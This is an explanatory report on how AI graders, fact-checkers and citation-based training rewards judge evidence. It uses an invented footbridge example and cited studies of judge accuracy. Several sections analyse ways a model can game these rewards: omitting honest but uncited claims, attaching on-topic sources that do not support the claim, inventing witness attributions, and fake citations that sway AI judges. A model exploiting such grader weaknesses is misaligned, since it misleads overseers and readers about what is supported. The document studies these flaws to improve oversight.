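# What counts as adequate evidence when AI systems grade or verify claims

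## What an AI verifier does and what it accepts as evidence

An AI verifier is an AI system that gives a verdict or a score on a claim. AI companies use verifiers to grade models' answers during training, and platforms and journalists use them to check what people post. Safety researchers study them as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Most verifiers are built around a judge, a language model that reads the claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim passes. Each verifier has a rule, written down or built into its code, about what counts as evidence. Most of these rules come from work on written sources that a program can fetch and an answer can cite.

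*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of language models as judges, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Its verdicts depended heavily on the information in the prompt. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but a judge cannot work out by reasoning what happened in some town last March, so for claims like that it depends on the evidence available to it.

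### Graders, fact-checkers and overseers

A grader scores a model's answers, either to compare models on a benchmark or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model toward outputs with high scores. For maths and code, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares a number or runs a test. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers are turning to language models for the many professional tasks that have no such test. These models score an answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The study rates candidate judges by their agreement with a stronger language model, so a judge could get full marks while repeating all of the stronger model's errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in the verdicts of even frontier models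 on rubric items for research reports and coding.

AI fact-checkers usually label public claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The last label applies when the system finds neither adequate support nor adequate refutation. Some of these systems now work at scale on the social network X, where the Community Notes programme lets users attach corrections to posts and has allowed AI systems to draft them since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that human raters judged helpful in June 2026. The raters still decide which notes appear. Before an AI writer may publish any notes, at least 95% of its 50 most recent ones must contain web addresses that load. This check confirms that the pages exist but does not examine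 their contents. Other fact-checkers start from pictures. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an AI agent that worked through 82 photographs from X in one night.

Judges have a harder job in scalable oversight, the set of methods by which a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervises a more capable AI system. Much of this work aims to produce training signals, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model awards the training reward for a stronger model's answer, and in one condition it first reads a critic's case. A weaker overseer often cannot redo the work, so it has to rely on what the stronger system or its opponent presents.

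### From text to verdict

The steps are much the same in all three settings, and a recurring invented example illustrates them. An AI system's answer contains the sentence "the footbridge at Marrow Lane was closed on 3 March because of flooding". Three pieces of evidence might be relevant: a notice on the council's website, a spoken statement from the bridge keeper, and a dated photograph of the bridge.

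Most verifiers first split the text into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring biographies written by language models, splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. It does this because the average ChatGPT sentence in the study contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported material. The Marrow Lane sentence has at least two atomic facts, that the bridge was closed on 3 March and that flooding was the reason. A photograph of a locked gate might support the first without showing whether the second is true.

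Splitting can also filter out statements that are not suitable for checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that earlier methods assumed every statement could be proved true or false, and they restricted checking to "verifiable" claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the same method, defines such a claim as one that describes a single event or state and should be verifiable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. The first condition usefully removes opinions and advice. The second, read strictly, would exclude the Marrow Lane claim before anyone had looked for evidence, if no reference work or news site covers so small a bridge. Not every system splits claims. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) checks the claim whole, on the ground that splitting introduces noise, and it outperformed recent splitting methods on two datasets.

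Next the verifier finds evidence or receives it. A fact-checker typically sends each claim to a search engine. *OpenFC* (2026) also trains one model to decide how to reword the query, which pages to inspect and when to stop. A grader that checks citations usually does no searching and reads the page at the address in the answer. Either way, the judge needs evidence in a form it can read. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, built an AI writer for Community Notes and found that state and local government websites frequently block automated retrieval. An election official may also explain an incident on Facebook, where the program may not be able to read the explanation and has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. A verifier might be unable to read the council's notice about Marrow Lane for the same reason.

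The third step is to judge support, meaning whether a source gives good reason to believe a claim. Under the test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the statement word for word. In the paper's example, a text with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, since the listener can do the subtraction. But P must belong to a body of stored material, such as a set of web pages or a database, so the test can't be applied to the bridge keeper's spoken words until somebody records them or writes them down.

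The judge often has only two labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) instructs the judge to give 1 if the page supports the facts and 0 if it does not, which includes facts that are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". The claim would therefore get a 0 if the page proved that the bridge stayed open all day on 3 March, and also if the page were about the council's recycling scheme.

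Last, the verifier turns the judgements into a verdict or a reward. Min and colleagues take a simple fraction:

score = (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the answer)

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a claim as supported only if all its parts are. If the judge finds support for the closure but none for the flooding, the sentence scores one half under the fraction but fails under the strict rule. The VeriScore method, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs with GPT-5 as the judge, combines the fraction with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, so a model gains little by stating only two safe facts.

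The choice of denominator matters as much. Citation measures with similar names can count different things, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, their survey of how researchers evaluate AI research agents. One system's "citation recall" covers only sentences that already carry a citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use the same name for a measure that covers every statement about the world, even the obvious ones. An uncited claim is therefore excluded from the first measure but lowers the score on the second. Training rewards for citations are based on measures like these.

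### Truth, support, citation and checkability

A claim can be true, be supported by evidence, carry a citation, or be checkable by a third party, and it can have any of these properties without the others. An answer can therefore get a high score at the end of this process without being accurate.

Suppose the river rose before dawn on 3 March and the keeper locked the gate for an hour. Nobody else noticed, the keeper has since forgotten, and the water left no mark. The claim that this happened is true, but nobody can now check it or cite any evidence for it.

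A source can support a claim that is false. If a council clerk mistakenly posts a closure notice for the wrong bridge, a careful reader has good reason to believe the notice, and an answer can cite it. Min and colleagues found a real case in a Wikipedia article about the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala. One sentence said the film *Kick* won him several awards as a debut director, but a table listed only one. A judge that read only the sentence would have accepted a false claim.

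A citation can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. For example, an answer might say that a bridge was closed when it was open, and link to the council's home page, which doesn't mention any bridge. Early AI search engines often made this kind of error. Liu and colleagues audited four of them in early 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. For one of these products, Perplexity, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so readers could infer almost nothing about support from the presence of a citation. Newer agents still have trouble. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a set of 100 research tasks on which the best system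 reached 65% on citation quality. The paper also distinguishes citations to real pages that don't support the claim from citations to pages that don't exist.

A claim can be checkable even if it is false and comes with no evidence. If a model makes up the figure that the Marrow Lane footbridge is 40 metres long, it has offered no evidence or source, and the figure may well be wrong, but anyone with a long tape measure can check it in ten minutes. Someone can also have good evidence for a claim that others cannot check. A friend who hears about the closure from the keeper has good reason to believe it, but a stranger who cannot reach the keeper has no way to check. Checkability also depends on who is checking. A person can read the official's Facebook post, but DiResta's program may not be able to.

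The designers of these methods mostly know that support and truth differ. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) lists as a limitation that its judge measures support, not correctness. Problems arise when a claim is treated as false because a document is missing. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven contradicted an article as a whole, often because the article omitted something it should have included if it were true. Three were mistakes by the annotators. In one of these, the annotators had rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore. Checking the wrong page had led to a false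 rejection, which is a refusal to credit a claim that is true and adequately supported.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a judge

Labels such as "supported" hide differences of degree. The likelihood ratio measures them. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

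A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change anyone's belief. Evidence favours the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. The updated odds, called the posterior odds, are the odds held beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose it rained hard in early March, and before hearing from anyone, a judge puts the probability that flooding closed the bridge on the 3rd at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The keeper then says that it did. Suppose the keeper would say this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.04 if it were false, perhaps by mixing up two dates. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 20. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 1/4 × 20 = 5, so the posterior odds are 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

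The formula has no term for whether evidence is written, spoken or photographed. A council notice with a ratio of 20 would change the judge's odds as much as the keeper's report did. If the judge had both, a second multiplication would be justified only if the reports were independent, resting on separate observations. If the clerk wrote the notice because the keeper had phoned the council, the notice adds little evidence.

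So far this supports counting the keeper's word as evidence. But a judge grading an AI system's answer reads only the system's report of what the keeper said, which is different evidence with a different likelihood ratio. Suppose training has rewarded the system for persuasive answers, and it writes "the bridge keeper confirmed this" in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 40% of cases where it is false. The ratio falls to 2, the posterior odds to 1 to 2, and the probability that the claim is true to 33%, even though the keeper is as honest as before. An AI system can also invent a council notice, but the judge can check for one by opening the link.

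Many verifiers in use would accept the notice and ignore the keeper and the photograph. Under such a rule, the Marrow Lane claim fails whenever the council posted no notice or its website blocks automated programs, however good the other evidence is. The rule discards good evidence if the ratio is 20, but if the ratio is 2, it stops an AI system from earning credit for a witness it may have made up. A judge that sees only the answer cannot tell which ratio applies.

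## How citation rewards score a claim and how accurate their judges are

A citation reward is the part of a training score that depends on whether an answer's claims carry citations and whether the cited text supports them. It sets in advance how much a model gains by reporting what the bridge keeper said. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete formula for a research agent of the same name, which first came out in November 2025. The agent searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Two agents from 2026, DeepRubric and Dr.Credit, use variants of this reward that score a claim like the keeper's quite differently.

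### DR Tulu's formula

While DR Tulu researches a question, its software stores each piece of text that the search tools return with an identifier. The model attaches these identifiers to particular claims in its answer. To score the answer, a program first extracts the claims and lists the identifiers attached to each. A claim may have several identifiers or none.

The format score comes next and needs no judgement:

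format score = cited identifiers that exist in the store ÷ all cited identifiers

An answer that cites nothing gets a format score of 0.

The judge then gives each claim two marks. In the main training run this judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first mark, recall, measures support. If the claim has citations, the judge reads all the cited text together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge looks at the question and the answer and decides whether the claim needs one:

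recall of an uncited claim = 1 − (1 if it needs a citation, otherwise 0)

The model therefore loses nothing for a sentence such as "there are two possible explanations", but an uncited statement of fact gets 0. The second mark, precision, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not. Uncited claims automatically get a precision of 1.

A harmonic mean (the F1 score) combines the two marks, and a weighted sum gives the reward:

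claim score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × format score

Precision has very little effect in this formula. Text that supports a claim even partly is also relevant to it, so precision should be 1 whenever recall is above 0, and when recall is 0 the claim score is 0 anyway. In practice a claim scores 1 for full support, 2/3 for partial support and 0 for no support. The judge reads all the sources for a claim as one text, so a model can add three useless sources to a good one without lowering the score.

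### The keeper's claim in a four-claim answer

Suppose the bridge keeper tells an AI system by telephone what happened on 3 March. The system reports this accurately in an answer that makes three other claims.

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river gauge near Marrow Lane read 2.1 metres that morning | A river agency's page with the same reading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
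| The rain also closed a footpath and a car park | A news page that mentions only the footpath | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| The bridge keeper saw water on the deck and locked the gate | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It helps to take these events in order | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average recall is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.625, and the average claim score is 0.667. Both cited identifiers exist, so the format score is 1 and the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

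Now suppose somebody posts the keeper's words on a web page, and the system finds the page and cites it. The judge gives the claim a recall of 1 because the page contains the same words. The average recall rises to 0.875 and the reward to 0.95, although the page adds nothing new about the bridge. It rests on the same observation by the same keeper, so it is not an independent report. If its author had spoken to the keeper, the page would still be evidence that the AI system did not invent the witness. But it would get the same score if its author had copied the sentence from one of the system's earlier answers.

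The same formula gives the reward for other ways of handling the keeper's claim:

| What the answer does with the keeper's claim | Average claim score | Format score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it without a citation | 0.667 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cites a page that repeats it | 0.917 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Attaches an identifier that does not exist | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| Leaves it out | 0.889 | 1 | 0.93 |

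The invented identifier scores lowest, as it should, but leaving the claim out earns 0.13 more than reporting it honestly. A fifth option is to attach the identifier of a real page on the same subject, such as the river agency's. If the judge sees that the page does not support the claim, the claim scores 0, the same as without a citation. If the judge makes a mistake, the claim scores 2/3 or 1. A model therefore loses nothing by trying this, and its gain depends on how often judges make that mistake.

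These differences look small, but the training method can magnify them. All three agents use a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to one question (eight, for DR Tulu) and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In its usual form:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If eight answers are otherwise about equally good, the standard deviation of their rewards is small, and a few hundredths of a point can decide which of them the training reinforces. But the citation reward counts for less of the total than the score against a rubric, and an answer would gain by including the keeper's account if a rubric item required it. A rubric item is unlikely to require testimony that exists only in a phone call, because Shao and colleagues have a language model write the first rubrics from search results and later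 ones from the agent's searches and answers.

### How DeepRubric and Dr.Credit differ

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, use these weights for the total reward:

total = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × output format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

They compute claim scores as DR Tulu does and publish the judge's instructions. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, a number, a comparison or an attribution. Transitions, summaries of cited claims and restatements of the user's question need none. The keeper's claim is a concrete fact and an attribution, so it needs a citation and gets 0 without one. This lowers the four-claim answer's total reward by 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.03. The answer could have repeated the claim without a citation if the keeper had included it in the question.

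DeepRubric's format score includes more than valid identifiers:

format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here v is the share of cited identifiers that exist, and m is the share of cited passages that are long enough to be meaningful. d measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1. An answer with six real sources can therefore score higher than an answer with two, even if the extra four support nothing.

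Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, put more weight on the rubric and less on citations:

total = 0.70 × rubric + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × searching + 0.05 × length

Their citation reward again gives 0.4 to valid identifiers and 0.6 to support. But each claim's score is now the harmonic mean of the support its sources give jointly and the fraction of those sources that support the claim on their own. If one of two sources fully supports a claim and the other is irrelevant, the claim scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, so padding a claim with irrelevant sources lowers its score.

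The larger difference is that Dr.Credit's reward doesn't test for missing citations. The judge receives only cited claims, so the keeper's claim drops out of the average, and the model neither gains nor loses by including it. The choice of denominator again determines how testimony is scored, this time with the opposite result. A made-up claim without a citation also drops out, so the citation reward doesn't penalize it. The agent is still instructed to cite every non-trivial factual claim, but the citation reward doesn't enforce this.

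DeepRubric and Dr.Credit also define support differently, and neither definition is stricter in every case. Under DeepRubric's instructions, support is full if the source backs "most" of the statement and partial if it backs "more than half", two conditions that overlap almost entirely. The Dr.Credit judge has to split the claim into its factual parts and give full marks only if the source directly supports all of them, including names, numbers and dates. A shared topic or a plausible inference does not count, and in doubtful cases the judge must choose the lower score. If a source backs three parts of a four-part claim, the claim could get full or partial marks under DeepRubric but only partial marks under Dr.Credit. If the source backs only one part, the claim gets partial marks under Dr.Credit and none under DeepRubric.

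### What the store of citable text can hold

The citation reward can credit a factual claim only through text in the store, which limits the claims a model can be rewarded for making. DR Tulu's store holds snippets from web searches, the text of web pages and paragraphs from scientific papers. Phone calls and photographs don't get identifiers, although a web page that describes a photograph could get one.

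DeepRubric's store was even narrower during training. The agent searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and a collection of scientific papers, and could use the live web only in the final tests. That Wikipedia copy could not mention a later flood at a small bridge, even if many newspapers had covered it. Dr.Credit works with live web pages, but the model may cite only pages it has opened successfully, not search snippets. A second model condenses each page to an extract of at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so any sentence it leaves out cannot be used as evidence.

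The store's contents also depend on chance. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice and compared the top ten results. On average, 7.67 results matched when they repeated the query almost immediately, and 6.01 matched when they waited a week. A true claim with a single obscure source may therefore earn credit on some attempts but not others.

The rubric part of the reward has a similar limit. Zhu and colleagues build DeepRubric's rubrics from the Wikipedia copy and the papers, and documents support every factual item. Dr.Credit trains on the same questions and rubrics. An agent that phoned a witness would get no reward for the call from either part, unless the witness confirmed something already in the documents.

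### Pages on the right topic that do not support the claim

All of this assumes that the judge can tell whether a text supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested that ability on American legal writing, where lawyers often cite an exact page of an earlier case. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, some unchanged and others corrupted in one of three ways. The easiest corruption replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, a harder one used another case from the same document, and the hardest changed only the page number. The judge read the passage and the text of the cited page, then answered yes or no with a reason.

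Across 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the judges caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller Claude models, though it rejected the fewest valid citations, about 4% in opinions.

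GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted 86.9% of the valid citations in opinions, 0.2% of those to unrelated cases and 40.2% of those to the wrong page. Its "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of several hundred if the alternative is an unrelated case, but only about 2.2 (86.9 ÷ 40.2) if the alternative is the wrong page of the right case. For GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in DR Tulu's training, the ratio is about 1.4 (80 ÷ 58), so its "yes" is close to no evidence.

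Verma then looked at the wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted. In one example, a passage says that statements must be analysed in context and cites a case about Donald Trump's casinos. The substituted page describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted it and quoted a sentence about context that is not on the page. In roughly two-thirds of the missed errors, GPT-5's stated reason was that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that it does not contain. Among the misses where the passage attributed a direct quotation to the case, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, which a simple text search would have detected.

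A second prompt, written to address these failures, told the judge to check whether quoted words were on the page, to ignore mere similarity of topic, and not to claim that a page states something unless the words or a close paraphrase are there. With this prompt, the judges caught 10–28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 7–36 points more in briefs, but they also rejected 1–25 points more of the valid citations. The tradeoff was much worse for some models than for others. In opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and rejected only 1 point more of the valid citations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19 points more and rejected 24 points more. The Dr.Credit judge has similar instructions, so it may well show a similar tradeoff, but the size would depend on the model.

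These numbers may not apply directly to research agents. Legal arguments often work by analogy, which makes support harder to judge than it is for a river level. Some of the corrupted citations may still be valid, since a neighbouring page can make the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with the test's labels in 84–88% of a small sample, so the judges' true miss rates may be somewhat lower. Newer models may also do better. But any citation judge could make the same mistake. A page about flooding near Marrow Lane shares its topic and most of its vocabulary with the claim that the keeper locked the gate. If GPT-4.1-mini accepted such a page as often as it accepted wrong pages in opinions, 58% of the time, attaching the page to the keeper's claim would raise the expected citation reward from 0.80 to about 0.89.

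*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports that Qian and colleagues (2026) showed the same weakness in citation judges, which accept claims that the cited passage does not warrant. The judges in all this work had the text to read, and a judge that sees only the citation has even less protection against being swayed by it.

### Judges that reject good citations

The opposite error matters just as much for training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compares eight judge models on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. The pairs all come from one long report on 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes. The researchers corrupted about 60% of the claims with 19 kinds of edit, such as wrong dates, swapped causes and exaggerated figures. Six language models proposed labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled any disagreements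 between the models. Only 18.4% of the pairs passed on factual support.

The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the crudest. They more often erred by rejecting sources that did support the claim. The share of supported claims they rejected ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a model in training would get no credit for almost half of its good citations.

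Overall accuracy scores don't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.649, which the study treats as statistically indistinguishable. But the published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 unsupported claims and rejected about 21 supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12 and rejected about 54. A model trained against GPT-5.4-mini would learn that loose citations are often rewarded. GPT-OSS-120B would give it little reason to cite at all. The researchers suggest that such a judge could teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little, but they did not train a model to test this.

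A more expensive judge would not solve the problem, because cost per decision varied by a factor of 49 across the eight models and did not predict accuracy. The accuracy ranking also depended on the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last at deciding whether a source was relevant and second at deciding whether it supported the facts, although the differences on support were within the margin of error. Shah and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that the definition of an error changes the ranking of citation verifiers. DeepRubric and Dr.Credit define partial support so differently that the best judge for one reward may not be the best for the other.

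The study covers a single report in which most claims were wrong by design, so the balance of errors could differ on ordinary answers. If four in five claims were supported, the same rejection rates would produce many more false rejections, and there would be fewer bad citations for a lenient judge to accept. Two of the eight judges had helped propose the labels. Statistical methods can allow for a judge's known error rates, but only if someone first measures those rates on claims like the ones the judge will grade.

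### Judges with an incomplete record

A judge can also go wrong because its evidence is incomplete. Shah and colleagues tested this with RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. A new RFC often replaces an old one, and the publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old document as if it still applied. The judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

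With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would also have done. The researchers then removed half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record, texts only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
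|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did better with no record than with an incomplete one. In most of the missed cases, the judge approved the answer without raising any problem. The drop recurred when the researchers removed a different random half of the entries. It also occurred when the record indicated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

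With half of the replacements missing from the record, a replaced document had a 50% chance of showing no replacement, and a document still in force had a 100% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so a record showing no replacement should have roughly halved the odds that the document had been replaced. Gemini's catches fell from 23 to 1, about what one would expect if the missing entry were almost conclusive evidence that the document was still in force. However, the judges had no indication in that condition that the record had gaps, and it is reasonable to trust an official-looking record. The council's list of closures raises the same problem. If it leaves out half of the small bridges, the absence of Marrow Lane is weak evidence that the bridge stayed open, but a judge that takes the list as complete would treat the keeper's claim as refuted.

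The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back wrong objections. The test included documents that a newer RFC had amended but not replaced, so citing them was correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 such citations when it had only the texts, to none when it had the incomplete record, and to 8 again when the record came with the warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other in each case. They caution that the result rests on a few dozen documents from one collection, where a replacement usually looks much like its predecessor.

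### The case for citation rewards

Citations are still worth rewarding despite these errors. A reader who doubts a claim can open the source, which is much better than having nothing to check. DR Tulu attaches a specific snippet to each cited claim, while many commercial systems give only the address of a whole page. The format score also penalizes made-up identifiers without needing a judge, because a program can check whether an identifier exists.

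DR Tulu's citations also improved during reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of scientific questions, their precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and their recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The benchmark's judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agent had not just learned the preferences of GPT-4.1-mini. But it may have learned a weakness that both models share. In Verma's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 41% of the wrong pages in court opinions, so some of the improvement could come from citations that are on topic but don't support the claim.

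How much of the improvement came from the citation reward is also unclear. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge slowed training. In a side experiment from that point, runs with and without the reward ended with almost the same average score across four benchmarks, 60.6 and 61.2 respectively. In the main run, however, citation quality later fell, and the researchers turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. Most likely, the model learns to cite well early in training and gradually gets worse at it without the reward.

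Giving the keeper's claim a score of 0 is defensible if the grader cannot distinguish an honest report from an invented one, because any higher score would reward inventions too. But DR Tulu's formula also gives 0 to a claim that the system made up and to a claim that its cited source contradicts, so this reward gives a model no more reason to telephone the keeper than to invent one.

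## What citations do to judges and to the models they train

When AI judges compare two chatbot answers, for a benchmark or to produce training data, they often see the citations but not the cited sources. A citation should count in an answer's favor only if the system cites supported sentences more often than unsupported ones. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity in 2023 cited both about equally often. A judge should therefore have ignored its citations. But citations sway both AI judges and human voters, and developers train models on the preferences of both.

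### Judges that cannot open the source

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) introduces CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in AI judges. One of these is authority bias, the tendency to trust a statement because it names an authority. The judge compares two answers to a question, then compares them again after GPT-4 has added an invented citation to one. In one illustration, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of an imaginary book subtitled "The Art Of Decimal-Comparison". An invented source is not evidence, so the verdict should stay the same.

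Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Ye and colleagues also measured how often repeating a prompt gave the same verdict.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after an invented citation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
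| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The citation test used only 150 comparisons, so the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance, but ChatGPT's is far too large for that. The measure counts every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the citation. In the paper's case study, however, the judge gave the fake citation as a reason for its preference. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations. Ye and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which invented citations made judges less accurate.

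Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to raise a model's score by exploiting authority bias, and failed. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. In one attempt, they collected real references for 11 broad subjects, such as cybersecurity, and appended them to every answer on that subject. In the other, they chose five to seven references to fit GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the tested model's answer in academic format. The scores fell by 49% and 48%, respectively. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as its reason for marking an answer down.

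In another experiment with the same judge, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in every answer, and the score fell by only 13%. The answers came from a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4o-mini penalized unnecessary references more than false statements.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. CALM added a single citation, invented to fit the answer. Its paired answers were also often close in quality, so a small advantage could reverse a verdict. Feuer and colleagues added many real references that often had little to do with what the answer said, and their benchmark's instructions tell the judge to value concision. Nobody varied these factors one at a time. Most likely, one relevant citation helped an answer with the judges of 2024, and many loosely related ones hurt it. The judge's reaction did not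 depend on whether the source existed in either study, because the judge could not look it up.

Reading a judge's explanations could reveal bias from citations, because the judges in both studies sometimes named citations as a reason. But *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels for an answer's date and origin also shifted verdicts, and judges rarely mentioned those labels in their explanations.

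### How people vote on answers with citations

People who vote on AI answers can open the cited sources, but they may not bother. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from the public on AI systems that search the web. Users typed a question, received answers from two anonymous models and could vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the site gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes, with users in 136 countries.

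To see which features of an answer went with winning, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

log odds that answer A beats answer B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's feature − B's feature)

The difference in the feature is normalised, and a positive β means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.21. The researchers then had a language model check about 800 conversations, comparing each cited page with the claim it accompanied. For citations that supported the claim, β was 0.29, so one more unit of them went with 34% higher odds of winning. For irrelevant citations, β was 0.27, or 31% higher odds. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

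If voters cannot tell these citations apart, a reward model (a model that learns to predict human preferences and supplies the reward in training) would learn from their votes to reward an irrelevant citation nearly as much as a good one. But the two effects may be less equal than they appear. The labels came from an AI judge, and some citation judges reject many sources that do support the claim. If this one did too, some of the citations it labeled irrelevant were good, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they should. The analysis is also only correlational. Users preferred longer answers (β = 0.33), and a longer answer has room for more citations of every kind.

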